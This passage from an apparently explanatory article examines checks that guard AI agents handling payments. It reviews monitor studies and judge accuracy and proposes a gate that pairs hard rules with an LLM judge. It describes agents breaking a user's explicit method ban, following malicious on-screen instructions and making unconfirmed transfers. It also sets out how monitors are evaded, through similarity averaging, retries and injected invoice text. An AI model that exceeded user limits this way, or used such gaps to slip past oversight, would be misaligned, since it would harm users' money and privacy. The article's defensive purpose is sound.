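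Liu and colleagues added the rating because similar descriptions can mean different operations, such as finding a restaurant and booking one. But the average makes an alarm harder to trigger when the wording is similar, which is the case the rating was meant to handle. If $s$ is 0.96, the first term contributes only 0.022, so the model must rate the goal below about 0.27 to trigger an alarm. With the same threshold and no similarity term, any rating below 0.65 would be enough. The system would therefore allow the 4,000-euro payment if the judge rated it 0.30, even though a rating that low means the judge had recognised the problem.

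Two further tests can each trigger an alarm on their own. One compares the agent's plan with the assigned plan, counts the changed steps and links, and divides by the total number of steps and links. The alarm threshold is 0.40. For example, the plan "ask the user, then pay" has two steps and one link. Leaving out the question changes one step and one link, so it scores 2/3 and triggers the alarm. Changing the amount alters only one step, so it scores 1/3 and does not trigger the alarm. A missing approval counts for less in a longer task because the test divides by the length of the plan. Leaving out a question in the middle of a ten-step chain scores 0.20, which is also below the threshold.

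The other test raises an alarm if it finds even one conflict between the evidence from different agents. It would catch two agents reporting different bank balances, but it would miss an amount above the user's cap if all the agents agreed on it. Adding these checks to the rest of the system helped teams finish their work, raising scores by 3.0 to 9.3 points on three benchmarks, in one run each. The study didn't measure how many deviations the alarms caught.

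Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, place similarity checks between agents that select and run statistical methods. Most of these "semantic checkpoints" compare the embeddings of two successive outputs, such as the chosen method and the plan for the code. The thresholds start between 0.25 and 0.35, which the developers chose by measuring the similarity of unrelated texts from the same field. A pass therefore shows only that two outputs are probably related. A separate agent also uses a checklist to confirm that the code uses the chosen method and saves the required outputs.

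In one test, the user forbade a family of methods called Sobol indices and asked for an alternative such as Chatterjee's. The code used the method the system had selected in all three runs with checkpoints, but in only one of three without them. The paper presents this as success, although the system selected Sobol in all three runs with checkpoints, so each of them broke the user's instruction. In one of these runs, a checkpoint rejected Sobol, the system proposed it again, and the second proposal passed. The only run that used Chatterjee's method had no checkpoints, and its code differed from the selected method by accident.

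Checking each step only against the one before it lets a mistake made at the start carry through to the end. A fixed rule that compared the final code with a list of forbidden methods would have stopped all three runs. The household gate likewise compares the payment with the user's recorded constraints and ignores the agent's plan.

### Conditions without an exact rule

Some instructions, such as a request for "an appropriate gift" or to read only "relevant" files, can't be checked exactly against a list of permitted values. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, argue that nobody can list every unwanted action in advance, because an agent can do something harmless and permitted that has nothing to do with the task. They call an action misaligned if it follows someone else's instructions, has unauthorised or unwanted consequences, or can't reasonably contribute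 to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful attempt can still be aligned.

The DeAction study collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and human annotators labelled 1,000 of them as misaligned. The annotators agreed closely, so people can apply the definition of misalignment consistently even though it can't be written as code. DeAction uses a language model to judge each action before it takes effect. It first runs a quick check that approves obvious steps. For the rest, it looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the task.

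| Judge, using GPT-5.1 Thinking | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8% |

With the other three models in the study, about half of the alarms from the two older methods were false. Even the best judge missed nearly a quarter of the misaligned actions. Well-disguised malicious instructions sometimes got past the quick check, so a payment should always get the full analysis.

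In live tests, where agents could revise a flagged action, DeAction reduced attack success from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude and rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's agent.

The errors in *HINTBench* are closer to those of a payment agent. In one example, private notes reach the wrong contact, and in another, the agent submits a transfer without confirming the account and amount. The benchmark contains 596 records of complete runs, which average 24 steps and involve no attackers. A judge has to decide whether a run was unsafe, find the unsafe steps and classify the failure.

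Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at recognising unsafe runs. Its score fell to 45.9 when it also had to find the unsafe step and assign it to one of five broad categories, and to 36.1 with twelve narrower ones. No model reached 37 on the twelve-category task, even though a location within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Scores may be lower in everyday use, because the benchmark kept only runs on which all three annotators agreed. Newer models may do better. But a failed rule identifies whether the payee or the amount needs correcting, which a judge can't do if it only recognises that a run is unsafe.

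Learned judges also take time. DeAction's analysis took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. It makes sense to run the exact rules first, so that the judge doesn't review calls the rules would refuse anyway.

### Setting thresholds and judging the whole pipeline

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common violations are. Suppose 1% of payments break a constraint, and a judge catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of correct payments. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are violations, and the judge catches 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct ones:

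$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 0.16$$

Only about 16% of the alarms are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise this to about 66%, while catching every violation would raise it only to 17%.

A judge's published precision can mislead if violations are rarer in use than in the test data. DeAction's 89.9% precision was measured on a collection in which 44% of the actions were misaligned. The published scores imply that it flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of actions were violations, about one alarm in ten would be real. A builder has to estimate how often the agent commits violations before deciding what an alarm should trigger. If most alarms are false, asking the user a quick question is easier to justify than refusing the action.

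A threshold should also reflect what is at stake. If $p$ is the probability that a payment is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of bothering the user, asking is worthwhile when

$$pL>c$$

This assumes that the user would notice the mistake. If a question costs the equivalent of 1 euro in time and attention, the checker should ask about a 20-euro payment when $p$ exceeds 5%, and about a 240-euro payment when it exceeds about 0.4%. The formula needs probabilities that match real frequencies. Of all the payments that a judge rates as 5% likely to be wrong, about one in twenty should be wrong. *Think Before You Act* warns that decision models don't guarantee this. Checking a judge's accuracy at 0.4% would take thousands of labelled payments, so an exact rule is better wherever one exists.

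Retries weaken a learned judge further. If a judge misses a given kind of wrong payment 10% of the time and the agent gets three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. An exact rule gives the same answer each time it checks the same payment. Testing single calls would not reveal the effect of retries, so the builder has to test the agent, the checks and the retries together.

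A test of combined checks should count the violations that took effect, the legitimate tasks that agents finished and the questions users had to answer. It should also measure the added time and report separate figures for amounts, payees, accounts and approvals. Removing one check at a time shows what each contributes. Sending calls back to the agent at random, as often as the judge does, shows how much of the benefit comes from giving the agent a second try.

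A perfect score also needs a margin of error. The NOMOS gate let no attack reach its goal in 288 banking runs. If those runs were independent, the calculation used for the drift guard's 56 misses gives an upper limit of about 1% on the attack success rate, so an attacker with 1,000 tries might still succeed about ten times. The runs were not fully independent, because the benchmark has only 144 combinations of task and attack. If repeats of a combination always ended the same way, the limit would be about 2.1%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

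### A pipeline for the household payment

The original household instruction contains only conditions that code can test. Suppose the user adds "Pay only for the work on the logo." Invoices can describe that work in many ways, so this condition needs a judge. The complete check could be:

```
decide(call):
    failed = every hard rule that the call breaks
    if failed is not empty:              refuse, and list the failed rules

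    reasons = []
    if total > 250.00 and not approved:  add "above 250 euros"
    p = judge(invoice, "Is every item on this invoice for the logo?")
    if p < 0.95 and not confirmed:       add "may include other work"

    if reasons is not empty:             ask the user about this payment
    allow
```

The hard rules are the tests from the household gate: a valid grant, the right payee, account and currency, and a total within both the cap and the invoice amount. Their inputs come from the tool call and records the agent can't change. The judge receives the invoice and one question. A sentence in Anna's invoice could trick the judge into answering "yes", but the payment could still go only to her saved account, within the cap, and the agent would still need approval for any payment above 250 euros.

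Three calls show the possible outcomes:

| Call | Hard rules | Judge's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 euros to Anna Keller, for an invoice that lists only logo design | All pass | 0.98 | Allow |
| 240 euros to Anna Keller, for an invoice that lists 150 euros for the logo and 90 for web hosting | All pass | 0.10 | Ask |
| 4,000 euros to Anna Keller, for an invoice that lists only logo design | The cap fails | Not needed | Refuse |

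In the second case, the program shows the user the amount, the payee, the account and the two items on the invoice. If the user agrees, the program records an exception for this invoice and runs the whole check again. If the invoice were for 320 euros, the same question would also cover the approval, so the user would answer only once. In the third case, the similarity of 0.96 that let the payment pass under the weighted average does not affect the result.

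A similarity score could also mark unrelated steps for later review, but `decide` never uses it. If the judge crashes or takes too long, the program should treat the judge's probability as 0, so that it asks a question and never makes the payment.
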